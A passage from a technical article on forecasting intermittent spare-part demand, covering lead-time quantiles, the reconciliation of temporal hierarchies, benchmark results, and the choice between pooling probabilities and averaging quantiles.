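A forecast distribution is therefore called coherent if it gives positive probability only to outcomes in which the monthly values sum to the quarterly and yearly values. The planner can then read the quantile for any period from the same set of outcomes, but those quantiles still will not add up, and forcing them to do so makes them worse. In *Properties of the reconciled distributions for Gaussian and count forecasts*, Zambon, Agosto and colleagues (2023) forecast daily counts of extreme price movements in five sectors of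 the credit market. The mean absolute error for the total was 1.10 when they used the median of the total and 1.24 when they used the sum of the sector medians.

Correct monthly distributions don't determine the annual one either. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a part has dropped out of use, and if it hasn't, it has a 0.08 chance each month of selling 5 units. Seen from today, each month has a 0.04 chance of a sale. The 97.5% quantile for the year is 15 units, compared with 10 if the months were independent, because a sale in one month makes later sales more likely. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* notes that assuming independence when adding up products also typically understates the uncertainty of the total.

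### From a monthly forecast to a lead-time quantile

The most direct method uses past errors in forecasting the total. For a lead time of m months, the forecaster goes back through the history, forecasts the next m months from each starting point s, and records the error $e_s$ in the total. Kernel density estimation then replaces each error with a small bell curve of width h. With a current forecast of $\hat{y}$ for the total, the estimated distribution of lead-time demand is

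$$\hat{F}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \Phi\!\left(\frac{x - \hat{y} - e_s}{h}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and the stock level is the x at which this reaches τ. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos obtained their quantiles for the RAF parts from smoothed past errors. The method needs no assumption about how months are related, since any correlation between them is already in the errors of the totals.

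It fails when the history is short relative to the lead time. If the forecaster sets aside the first 24 of 84 months to get started, the other 60 contain 52 overlapping nine-month totals but only six separate ones. One large sale can appear in nine of the 52 errors (17%), enough to determine the 95% quantile alone. The smoothing also spreads the probability of zero demand over nearby values, some of them negative, but this does little harm at high quantiles. A change in the rate of sale does more harm, because the errors then come from a period when the part sold at a different rate.

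A second method simulates the future one month at a time. The forecaster draws a value for next month from the model, adds it to the series as if it had happened, updates the model, then draws the month after, and so on. Repeating the whole simulation 10,000 times gives 10,000 paths, and the 95% quantile of their nine-month sums is the stock level. The quarterly and annual totals in each path are sums of its monthly values, so quantiles computed from these paths are coherent across levels.

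Simulated paths omit any uncertainty that the model omits. For example, treating the 0.04 as known would give a stock of 10 units at the 97.5% level, instead of 15, for the part that may be out of use. The number of paths also limits how precisely high quantiles can be estimated. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026), in *Intermittent time series forecasting: local vs global models*, drew only 200 paths from their largest neural networks because simulation was slow, which leaves two paths above the 99% quantile. Several of their faster models instead produce a separate distribution for each future month. Adding up independent draws from these distributions would ignore the dependence between months.

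Bootstrapping replaces the model's distribution with past demand. Willemain and colleagues' version (WSS) first simulates which months have a sale, using the past frequencies of moving between empty and non-empty months. It then draws a past sale for each non-empty month and varies its size slightly. Zhou and Viswanathan's version (VZ) resamples the intervals between sales as well as their sizes. Both methods can produce lead-time totals larger than any in the history, but they draw only on past sales, and six years of data contain about seven sales for a part that sells in one month in ten. Resampling whole nine-month stretches would preserve the link between months, but there would be the same shortage of separate stretches as before.

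The last option is to fit a parametric distribution. The negative binomial, a common choice for counts, allows a variance larger than the mean but has only one peak. The hurdle-shifted negative binomial adds a separate probability of zero. The Tweedie distribution describes total demand in a period when the number of orders follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ and each order has a gamma-distributed size. Its probability of zero demand is $e^{-\lambda}$, and its variance is $\phi\mu^{\rho}$, where μ is the mean, φ is a dispersion parameter and ρ lies between 1 and 2.

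These families make the step to the lead time easy if months are independent and alike. The total of m Tweedie months is again Tweedie, with $m\lambda$ orders on average and the same order sizes, so

$$\mu_m = m\mu, \qquad \phi_m = m^{1-\rho}\phi, \qquad P(\text{no demand}) = e^{-m\lambda}.$$

A poor fit to single months may then matter less than it seems. The part that sells 10 units with probability 0.1 each month has a monthly mean of 1 and variance of 9. A negative binomial with the same mean and variance gives a 90% quantile of 3 for one month, when the correct value is 0. For nine months it gives 21, close to the correct value of 20. The independence assumption is harder to work around, because no distribution family accounts for the possibility that a part has gone out of use.

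### Projecting sampled outcomes

A forecaster who also uses the longer levels will have a forecast distribution for each month, quarter and year, and these will disagree. The simplest remedy extends point reconciliation. The forecaster draws one value for every period, multiplies the whole set by SG as if the values were point forecasts, and repeats this thousands of times. *FoReco and FoRecoML* (2026) describes R software that does this for temporal hierarchies, and *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2023) extends the approach to several products and period lengths at once.

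Every projected draw adds up across levels, but it may not be a possible outcome. Suppose a part sells only in tens, and a draw from its quarterly hierarchy has a sale of 10 units in the second quarter and zeros at all other nodes. Projecting this draw with structural scaling gives −2.92 units for the first quarter and 3.33 for the year.

The result also depends on how the forecaster pairs draws from different nodes. One heuristic by Jeon and colleagues amounts to reconciling the forecasts one quantile at a time. This in effect assumes that every month reaches its 95% value at once, the same assumption that produced the 60 units in the first table. Panagiotelis and colleagues instead choose G to minimise a score for the whole distribution, but this requires estimating 336 numbers for a monthly hierarchy.

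### Conditioning on the sums

Counts call for a method that never leaves the whole numbers. Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu proposed one in *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series*. Their method starts from the monthly forecasts and lists every possible path b, with its probability. It then multiplies that probability by the probability that each longer-level forecast gives to the path's total, and rescales the results to sum to 1:

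$$\tilde{p}(b) \;\propto\; \hat{p}(b) \prod_{j} \hat{p}_j(\text{sum of } b \text{ over node } j)$$

In their smallest example, each of two half-years has zero or one sale with equal probability, and the annual forecast is 0, 1 or 2 sales with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

| First half, second half | From the half-year forecasts | Annual forecast for that total | Product | Reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
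| 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.417 |
| 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.167 |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.167 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.250 |

The original half-year forecasts gave no probability to negative or fractional sales, so no path contains them. The chance of a sale in each half-year falls from 0.5 to 0.417 because the annual forecast favours a year with no sales.

A monthly hierarchy has too many paths to list, so the forecaster samples them. Corani and his co-authors used a general-purpose sampler that took two to three minutes per series. Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani (2022), in *Efficient probabilistic reconciliation of forecasts for real-valued and count time series*, introduced a faster algorithm, Bottom-Up Importance Sampling (BUIS):

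1. Draw a large number of monthly paths from the base forecasts.
2. Take the shortest of the longer levels. Weight each pair of months by the probability that the two-month forecast gives to its sum, and redraw the pairs in proportion to these weights.
3. Join the surviving pairs and repeat for the four-month totals and the year.
4. Weight the resulting paths by the forecasts for quarters and half-years, which do not nest inside the four-month blocks, and redraw once more.

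In a test on a small hierarchy, BUIS processed 100,000 paths in about 0.2 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the general sampler. When the levels disagree strongly, BUIS keeps few of the paths, so it needs more draws.

A more basic weakness of conditioning is that it can count the same evidence twice. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each level's forecast is independent evidence about future demand. Corani and his co-authors compare this to combining readings from different noisy sensors. But the monthly and annual forecasts for a spare part come from the same few sales, so they aren't independent.

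The part that sells 5 units with a chance of 0.04 shows how much this can matter. Let the monthly forecasts be exactly right, and let the annual forecast be exactly right too, so that the levels already agree and there is nothing to correct. Point reconciliation would leave such forecasts alone. Conditioning squares the probability of each annual total and rescales:

| Sales in the year | Correct probability | After conditioning |
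|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 | 0.792 |
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.198 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.010 |
| 3 or more | 0.011 | 0.000 |

Mean annual demand falls from 2.4 units to 1.1, and the 95% quantile falls from 10 to 5. Adding the other four levels makes the error far worse. With correct forecasts at all six levels of the monthly hierarchy, conditioning would reduce the chance of at least one sale in the year from 39% to about 0.01%.

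Zambon, Agosto and colleagues call a milder form of this the concordant-shift effect. In one of their examples, two short-period forecasts have means of 0.5 and 0.8, which add up to 1.3, and the forecast for the total has a mean of 1.5. The reconciled total has a mean of 1.11, below both 1.3 and 1.5, because the distributions have long right tails and conditioning shortens them. With normal distributions, the reconciled mean for the total in such a hierarchy always lies between the sum of the short-period means and the mean of the total's own forecast, and the variance shrinks however much the forecasts disagree. With counts, the variance can also grow if the forecasts conflict so much that only unlikely paths fit them all.

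Shrinking helps if the base forecasts were too wide. In the credit-market data, the reconciled mean of the total was below both of its sources on 96% of 3,508 days. The 90% interval for the total narrowed from an average width of 6.9 to 3.3, and its coverage fell from 96% to 91%, closer to the target. However, the model had been fitted on these same days, and the hierarchy had only one longer sum to condition on.

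### Tests on car parts and disease counts

Two studies conditioned on the sums in temporal hierarchies with levels ranging from one month to one year. Corani and colleagues selected 219 series of car-part sales with an average demand interval below 2 and monthly sales always below 30 units; 94% of these series still count as intermittent. Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani used 1,046 series from the same collection, each with sales in at least ten months. Both studies fitted a negative binomial model at each level and held back the last year of data.

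They report skill scores, the difference between two losses divided by their average. A score of 0.4 means the loss was about a third lower, and a negative score means it was higher. The DRPS evaluates the whole distribution. The interval score is useful here because, when the lower end of a 90% interval is zero, it equals 20 times the pinball loss at τ = 0.95 plus actual demand, so it ranks forecasts by the accuracy of their 95% quantile.

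| Level | 219 parts: DRPS, counts against Gaussian | 219 parts: interval score, counts against base | 1,046 parts: interval score, counts against base | 1,046 parts: interval score, Gaussian against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.63 | −0.08 |
| Two months | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Quarter | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Four months | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Half-year | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
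| Year | 1.14 | 1.22 | 0.22 | −0.17 |

Conditioning improved on the base forecasts at every level in both samples. Averaged over the levels of the smaller sample, it also beat Gaussian reconciliation by 0.51 on the DRPS, 0.35 on scaled absolute error and 0.22 on the interval score. The very large annual gains in that sample are probably due more to poor base forecasts than to the merits of conditioning. The series are about four years long, so with one year held back the annual model was fitted to only three totals, and almost any information from the shorter levels would have helped.

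Gaussian reconciliation works poorly for counts because a normal distribution is symmetric and has no lower limit. For the part that has a 0.1 chance of selling 10 units, a normal distribution with the right mean and variance puts 37% of its probability below zero. Its median is 1 instead of the true 0, and its 95% quantile is 5.9 instead of the true 10. In the larger sample, Gaussian reconciliation gave considerably higher absolute error than no reconciliation, with a skill score of −0.49.

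Cutting off the negative part of the distribution doesn't solve the problem, because it raises the mean. For the same item, the monthly mean rises from 1 to 2.8 units and the annual total from 12 to about 34. Corani and colleagues found that this method scored worse than plain Gaussian reconciliation, by 0.06 on monthly DRPS and 0.36 on annual DRPS. On 135 series of hospital patient counts, where the numbers were high enough for symmetric distributions to fit, the Gaussian and count methods performed almost identically.

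The second study also included weekly syphilis cases in 50 American series, where the interval scores deteriorated as the periods lengthened. The skill score against the base forecasts was 0.45 for weeks and 0.25 for four weeks, but −0.08 for quarters, −0.21 for half-years and −0.22 for years. The longer periods matter most to a planner with a nine-month lead time. Intervals that are too narrow would explain the deterioration, and Corani and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals were sometimes too short, which they attribute to unmodelled correlation between the base forecasts.

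Neither study included parts as sparse as most of the RAF sample. Ten sales in about four years is one every five months, while the median RAF part sells about once every ten months. The calculation above suggests that double counting harms forecasts most for the sparsest parts, because every level then favours zero. Until someone tests the method on such parts, simulating paths from a single model seems a safer way to get coherent lead-time quantiles.

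### Eleven methods on four data sets

Damato and colleagues' *fable.intermittent* benchmark compared most of these ways of producing a distribution. Besides the RAF parts, they used 3,000 monthly series of car parts, daily sales of 118 pasta products and 280 daily series from Walmart. They scored forecasts for single months up to a year ahead and single days up to 28 days ahead, so the results concern the single-period forecasts used to build a lead-time quantile, not the quantile itself. The table shows the scaled pinball loss at τ = 0.995 for seven of the eleven methods.

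| Method | Car parts | Pasta | RAF | Walmart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical distribution | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.234 | 0.078 |
| Best-fitting standard distribution | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.221 | 0.079 |
| WSS bootstrap | 0.044 | 0.054 | 0.209 | 0.082 |
| VZ bootstrap | 0.097 | 0.052 | 0.364 | 0.071 |
| Exponential smoothing, negative binomial | 0.045 | 0.051 | 0.215 | 0.101 |
| Exponential smoothing, Tweedie | 0.044 | 0.053 | 0.221 | 0.084 |
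| ARMA with a Markov chain, Gaussian | 0.067 | 0.061 | 0.309 | 0.207 |

The historical distribution treats each past month as equally likely to recur. On the RAF parts, it nearly matched the best method, with a scaled root mean squared error of 0.703 against 0.702 and a loss at τ = 0.975 of 0.400 against 0.396. But at τ = 0.995, its loss was 12% higher than the WSS bootstrap's.

The amount of data explains this pattern. With 60 or 72 months of history, the historical 99.5% quantile is the largest monthly value on record. If past and future months are interchangeable and no two values are equal, the next month has a 1 in 73 chance of exceeding the largest of 72, or 1.4% instead of 0.5%. With the 12 or 18 months of the car-part series, the shortfall is greater, and the historical distribution ranked last. With five years of daily data, it ranked second on the Walmart series and tied for third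 on the pasta series.

VZ depended even more on long histories. It was the best method at both high quantiles for Walmart, but on the RAF parts it was the worst at τ = 0.975 and second worst at τ = 0.995. WSS did well on the RAF parts but less well on the daily data. Damato and colleagues suggest that WSS biases sizes upwards because it varies past sale sizes and rounds them to positive whole numbers.

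The group's own Tweedie method, TWEES, smooths the mean and the probability of a sale separately, then sets the dispersion so that the distribution's chance of zero is consistent with the smoothed probability of a sale. Across all four data sets, it ranked in the top three on squared error and on pinball loss at τ = 0.835. The Gaussian method shows the familiar problem with symmetric distributions. Its squared error on the RAF parts was 0.703, as good as the historical distribution's, but its pinball loss at τ = 0.5 was 0.536, compared with 0.316 for most methods.

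In the benchmark's reconciliation of pasta sales across products and brands, BUIS lowered the loss from 0.433 to 0.419 at τ = 0.75, but the loss barely changed at τ = 0.975 (0.138 to 0.139) and rose from 0.052 to 0.057 at τ = 0.995. Conditioning tends to shorten the upper tail, which could explain the lack of improvement at the two higher quantiles, though the study does not test this.

### One model per part or one for all

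All eleven methods are local, meaning they learn from one series at a time. A global model learns from every series in the collection, so it could use parts that have had a rare order to estimate how large one might be for other parts. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues compared the two approaches on more than 40,000 series in five data sets, including the RAF parts and the full set of Walmart items.

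TiDE, a small neural network, was the most accurate global model overall and generally beat the local models at the 80%, 90% and 95% quantiles. Larger networks were slower and less accurate. The choice of output distribution mattered mainly at the highest quantiles. With a Tweedie output instead of a negative binomial one, TiDE's scaled loss at the 99% quantile was lower on every data set, by between 0.13 and 0.97.

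The RAF parts were again an exception. Damato, Rubattu and their co-authors report that the historical distribution was best for these parts on squared error and at the 80% and 90% quantiles, although in their figures a local smoothing model has a slightly lower loss at 90% (1.08 against 1.10).

Their scaling shows how reliable the historical distribution is at high quantiles. They divide each loss by the historical quantile's loss on the data used to estimate it, so a historical quantile that scores 1 did as well on new data as on old. On the RAF parts, the historical distribution scored 1.00 at the 80% quantile and 2.12 at the 99% quantile. At 99%, it scored 1.24 on the full Walmart data, which has more than five years of daily sales, and 4.16 on monthly vehicle sales with 18 months of history. A planner who judged a 99% stock level by how well it would have covered past demand would therefore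 underestimate its cost, by about half for the RAF parts.

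## Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

A planner who runs several methods on the same part gets several forecast distributions for the same lead time, and they may imply very different stock levels. The planner can take a simple average of these distributions by averaging either the probabilities that the methods give to each level of demand or the quantiles that they give at each probability.

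Averaging probabilities produces the linear pool. Let forecast $i$ have distribution function $F_i$, quantile $q_i(\tau)$ and weight $w_i$, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The pool is

$$F_{\text{pool}}(x) = \sum_i w_i F_i(x),$$

and its quantile is the smallest $x$ at which $F_{\text{pool}}(x)$ reaches τ. Quantile averaging works on the quantiles directly:

$$q_{\text{avg}}(\tau) = \sum_i w_i\, q_i(\tau).$$

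A simple average of N forecasts sets every weight to 1/N in either formula. Suppose two methods give these forecasts of lead-time demand:

| Demand | Forecast A | Forecast B | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.150 |

At τ = 0.9, A's quantile is 1 unit and B's is 6, so quantile averaging gives 3.5. In the pool, the probability that demand is at most 2 is only 0.85, so the pool's quantile is 6, the same as B's.

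A single method with a long tail can determine the pooled quantile in this way. If only one of N methods gives any probability to demand above some level, the pooled quantile lies above that level whenever that probability is greater than N(1 − τ). With two methods and τ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.2, which B exceeds by giving a demand of 6 a probability of 0.3. With nine methods and τ = 0.99, the threshold is only 0.09.

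### Same mean, different spread

Both averages have a mean of 1.225 units, halfway between A's 0.25 and B's 2.2. Their variances differ by a factor of two, at 4.47 for the pool and 2.24 for quantile averaging. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give the formula for the pool:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{pool}} = \sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i(\mu_i - \mu_{\text{pool}})^2$$

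The average of the two forecasts' own variances contributes 3.52 here, and the disagreement between their means adds 0.95.

Quantile averaging has no general variance formula, but Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) proved in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that it is always sharper than the pool, with a lower variance. It can also preserve the shape of the forecasts. Howerton and colleagues combine two normal distributions, one with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the other with mean 120 and standard deviation 5. Quantile averaging gives another normal distribution, with mean 110 and standard deviation 7.5, while the pool has two peaks and a standard deviation of 12.7.

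A sharper forecast doesn't always mean a smaller stock, as forecasts A and B show:

| τ | A | B | Quantile averaging | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The averaged quantile is zero only when every method's quantile is zero, so quantile averaging gives the lowest probability of no demand among the methods, 0.5 here, while the pool gives the average, 0.65. When τ is between these two values, a planner who averages quantiles may stock a part that a planner using the pool would not.

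Lichtendahl and colleagues tested the two averages on economists' forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better both when the pool was underconfident (too wide) and when it was overconfident (too narrow). The second result is surprising because quantile averaging gives a still narrower forecast, which would seem to make overconfidence worse, but they point out that a better shape can make up for this.

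Sharpness becomes a fault when the individual forecasts are too narrow, because averaging their quantiles does not widen them to allow for disagreement. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, cite several studies of expert judgement in which the pool was noticeably more accurate. One of those studies warns against quantile averaging because it tends to understate uncertainty.

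### Why pooling makes calibrated forecasts too wide

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that averaging different calibrated probability forecasts always produces an uncalibrated one. Suppose an aircraft part has a 0.18 chance of selling in a month when the fleet is both old and flying heavily, 0.10 when only one of these is true, and 0.02 when neither is. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. One forecaster knows only the fleet's age and the other only its flying hours. Both are calibrated if they forecast 0.14 when the condition they know about holds and 0.06 when it doesn't.

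| Conditions | Forecasts | Average | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and flying heavily | 0.14 and 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Only one of the two | 0.14 and 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

When the average is 0.14, the part sells 18% of the time. The average stays too close to the overall rate of 0.10 because neither forecaster knows that the other has also seen a reason to expect higher demand. At τ = 0.85, the planner should stock the part when both conditions hold, but the pooled quantile is zero. Averaging the quantiles also gives zero, because the two forecasts are identical in that case.

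Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to whole distributions, including those for counts. Their argument uses the probability each forecast gave to demand at or below the value that occurred. For counts, the cumulative probability jumps at that value, so the method uses a random draw from within the jump instead. If a forecast is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The pool's probability is the weighted average of the individual forecasts' probabilities. If those forecasts are calibrated, the average has a variance below 1/12 unless their probabilities are perfectly correlated, so demand falls too often near the middle of the pooled distribution and too rarely in its tails. When the individual forecasts are too narrow, their probabilities vary too much, and averaging helps by reducing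 that variance.

Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, measures the effect for a family of scores that includes the Brier score and a close relative of the DRPS. For two equally weighted count forecasts, the disagreement under the DRPS is

$$D = \frac{1}{4}\sum_k \left(F_A(k) - F_B(k)\right)^2,$$

which is 0.163 for the example. The pool's DRPS is lower than the average of A's and B's by exactly this amount, whatever demand turns out to be. But disagreement also widens the pool, raising the score that a planner would expect from the pooled distribution itself by D. If the individual forecasts are right about their own accuracy on average, the pool therefore understates its accuracy by twice the average disagreement. For continuous distributions, Krüger shows that quantile averaging is also underconfident, though sharper.

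A forecaster can correct the width of the pooled forecast by transforming its probabilities. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes several such non-linear pools, including the beta-transformed pool that Ranjan and Gneiting proposed. These pools have extra parameters that must be fitted to past forecasts, which is hard to do with a few years of sparse sales data.

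### The convexity guarantee

Quantile averaging has a guarantee at the single τ that sets the stock. As a function of the forecast $q$, the pinball loss consists of two straight lines that meet at actual demand. It is therefore convex, and

$$L_\tau\Big(\sum_i w_i q_i,\; y\Big) \le \sum_i w_i L_\tau(q_i, y).$$

The loss of the averaged quantile can never exceed the average loss of the individual quantiles. At τ = 0.9, the losses in the example are:

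| Actual demand | A (1 unit) | B (6 units) | Average of A's and B's losses | Averaged quantile (3.5) | Pooled quantile (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 4.50 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |

Because the inequality holds for every outcome, it also holds for the total loss over any number of periods. A planner who averages quantiles with equal weights will therefore have a total loss no higher than the expected loss from picking a method at random each period. However, the averaged quantile can have a higher loss than the best method. When demand is zero, its loss is 3.5 times that of A.

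Averaging quantiles gives a lower loss than the average of the individual losses only when demand falls between the individual quantiles. Zero demand never falls between them, since no quantile is below zero. For a part with no demand in 90% of months, averaging monthly forecasts can therefore produce this gain only in the other 10%. Over a nine-month lead time, the chance of no demand falls to about 0.39, so there are more chances for averaging to help.

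The pool has no such guarantee at a single τ. When there is no demand, its loss is 0.60, which is higher than the average of 0.35. Its guarantees apply to scores for the whole distribution, such as the DRPS, and Krüger notes that the pinball loss does not belong to his family of scores. Taylor and Meng proved that quantile averaging also does at least as well as the average forecast on the continuous version of the DRPS. This follows from the convexity argument, because that score adds up the pinball loss over all values of τ.

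### What the disagreement means

*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) interprets the linear pool as a set of alternative forecasts, each with probability $w_i$ of being the true one. Quantile averaging instead treats the forecasts as uncertain estimates of one true distribution.

Suppose that either A or B is exactly right, with equal probability, and that a shortage costs nine times as much as a leftover unit. Stocking the pooled quantile of 6 units has an expected cost of 4.8, compared with 6.0 for stocking 3.5 units. The pooled quantile must have the lower expected cost because the pool is the correct distribution when A and B are equally likely to be right.

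Howerton and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. Two of the four models assumed that immunity fades and two that it lasts, so their forecasts of total cases for the year were very different. Averaging probabilities produced one peak at 500 to 1,000 cases and another at 1,500 to 2,000. Averaging quantiles put the second peak between 1,000 and 1,500, a range that fitted neither assumption, and averaging probabilities scored better on 84% of simulated outcomes. Fading immunity had little effect on the number of cases in the worst week, so the models' forecasts of that number differed mainly because they estimated different transmission rates. Averaging quantiles scored better on 54% of simulated outcomes for the worst week, and on 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates.

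Forecasts for a spare part can disagree in both ways. If one method assumes that the part is going out of use and another assumes that it isn't, averaging their quantiles gives a stock level between the two that suits neither case. But if two smoothing methods give different rates because they react differently to the same few sales, the disagreement is closer to estimation error, and there is less reason to add it to the forecast's spread.

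### Whole units and sudden jumps

A planner cannot order 3.5 units and has to round. At τ = 0.9, rounding up to 4 adds at most 0.05 to the pinball loss, while rounding down to 3 can add 0.45, so rounding up is safer. Rounding up can still break the guarantee slightly, because if there is no demand, a forecast of 4 has a loss of 0.40, while the average loss of A and B is 0.35.

The problem is larger for a part that sells only in tens. If two methods give quantiles of 10 and 20, their average is 15, which is not a possible level of demand. Expected loss is linear between 10 and 20, so stocking 15 halves the extra loss from choosing the worse quantile but can't improve on the better one.

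Wang and colleagues chose the linear pool for their Walmart test partly because averaged quantiles may not be whole numbers. The pool needs full distributions, while a planner who averages quantiles needs only one number from each method. Some of Wang and colleagues' methods produced only quantiles, so they took 99 quantiles from each method, rounded them, repeated the highest to make 100, and used each value's share of the 100 as its probability. This discards everything above the 99% quantile. *Combining forecasts*, a note by Funk published by the UK government, describes fitting a normal distribution to six percentiles from each forecast before pooling.

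The pool keeps demand in whole units, but its quantile can jump as τ or the weights change. In the example, it is 2 units at τ = 0.85 and 6 at any higher τ. At τ = 0.9, the pooled quantile stays at 6 until A's weight reaches two thirds, then drops to 2, and drops to 1 at eight ninths. The averaged quantile falls steadily from 6 to 1 as A's weight rises. A tiny change in the estimated weights can therefore cut the pooled stock by two thirds, while a large change may leave it the same.

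An averaged quantile can also jump, because the individual quantiles do. At τ = 0.7, A's quantile is 0 and B's is 2, so their average is 1. If B's probability of demand of at most 2 were 0.69 instead of 0.70, B's quantile would be 6 and the average would be 3. Taylor and Meng exclude such cases by assuming that distribution functions rise continuously. For counts, taking the smallest value whose cumulative probability reaches τ makes the quantile unique but does not remove the jumps.

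### Medians and trimmed averages

One extreme forecast can shift either average considerably. Suppose a third method has a 0.9 quantile of 30 units. The average of 1, 6 and 30 is 12.3, but the median is 6.

A planner who uses the median does not have to choose between probabilities and quantiles. In *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, Hora and colleagues (2013) showed that taking the median of either gives the same distribution under certain conditions, and Taylor and Meng confirm this for any odd number of continuous forecasts. The median of an odd number of whole-number quantiles is also a whole number. Hora and colleagues found that the median is better calibrated than the pool when the forecasters are independent and calibrated, although Taylor and Meng note that the median distribution is still too wide.

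The median lacks the convexity guarantee, so its loss can exceed the average loss of the methods. In the example, if demand is 30, the median's loss is 21.6, while the three methods' average loss is 15.9. The median is also zero whenever more than half the methods have a quantile of zero, which may leave a part with sparse demand out of stock even though several methods recommend holding some.

Trimming drops some of the forecasts at each level of demand before averaging the rest. Suppose five methods put the probability that lead-time demand is at most 5 units at 0.70, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99. Their average is 0.892, so 5 units fall just short of a target of 0.9. Exterior trimming drops the highest and lowest values, which raises the average to 0.923 and makes 5 units enough. Interior trimming drops the middle value, which lowers the average to 0.885. Howerton and colleagues recommend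 exterior trimming when the pool is too wide, for example because the forecasts have very different centres, and interior trimming when the forecasts are too narrow and have similar centres.

### Which average suits which forecasts

Taylor and Meng compared these methods on forecasts of weekly Covid deaths in the United States, for the whole country, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. They scored 74 weeks of forecasts by the average pinball loss at 23 values of τ. The table shows the improvement over an equally weighted linear pool, so negative figures mean a worse score.

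| Combination | All 52 series | National series |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | −5.0% | 5.5% |
| Median | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Pool, exterior trimming | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Pool, interior trimming | −0.9% | −0.2% |
| Quantile averaging, exterior trimming | −1.2% | 5.5% |
| Quantile averaging, interior trimming | −7.6% | 5.4% |
| Beta-transformed pool | −1.4% | 14.6% |

The median did well without fitting, whereas the trimmed versions needed past scores to set the amount of trimming. Quantile averaging was worse than the pool overall but better at the most extreme upper quantiles. A planner with a high service target could therefore choose the wrong method by looking only at a score for the whole distribution.

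Results from other fields are also mixed. Taylor and Meng cite two studies of electricity prices that favour the pool, one that favours quantile averaging, and a study of wave heights in which the two were about equally accurate. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites work by Busetti in which quantile averaging did better when the individual forecasts had large biases. Biases in opposite directions cancel when a forecaster averages quantiles, but they widen the pooled distribution.

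More recent evidence supports choosing the averaging method according to how the individual forecasts err. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) combines 90 methods for forecasting extreme quantiles of financial returns. The linear pool did well, as did a trimmed mean that favoured more extreme forecasts, and both gave more extreme quantiles than the simple average. Shandross and colleagues report that the linear pool tends to be too wide for short-term disease forecasts, where the median of the quantiles has been reliable. For longer-term Covid projections, where the models were more overconfident, a trimmed pool performed best.

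These comparisons do not involve intermittent demand. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) and Wang and colleagues both use the linear pool. The general pattern suggests using the pool when the individual forecasts are overconfident, and quantile averaging or the median when they are calibrated or underconfident. Spare-part forecasts based on short histories may well be overconfident at the highest quantiles. The historical distribution, for example, is overconfident there when only six years of monthly data are available.

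A planner can check for overconfidence by counting how often demand exceeded each method's quantile. When demand comes in whole units, the planner should compare that frequency with the probability the method gave to exceeding the quantile, which may be lower than 1 − τ. For example, forecast A's 0.9 quantile is 1 unit, but A gives only a 5% chance of higher demand. If A were correct, demand would exceed 1 unit in only about four of 84 months, so the planner needs to combine the counts from many parts.

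## Equal weights or estimated weights

A planner who averages probabilities or quantiles also has to choose the weights. Weights fitted to past errors favor the methods that have been more accurate, but they often produce worse forecasts than equal weights, as Sanguri and colleagues found when demand was stable. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that Stock and Watson compared several weighting schemes in 2004 and found that the best were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data. They called this the forecast combination puzzle, because equal weights are among the options and the best possible weights therefore cannot do worse than equal weights.

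### The best weight for two forecasts

In 1969, Bates and Granger combined two forecasts of airline traffic in a paper reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010). *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces a table of the forecasts' monthly errors for 1953. The mean squared error was 196 for exponential smoothing, 188 for a Box-Jenkins model, and 150 for the simple average of the two forecasts.

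Suppose two unbiased forecasts have error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and their errors have correlation ρ. The first forecast gets weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, which keeps the combination unbiased. Its error variance is

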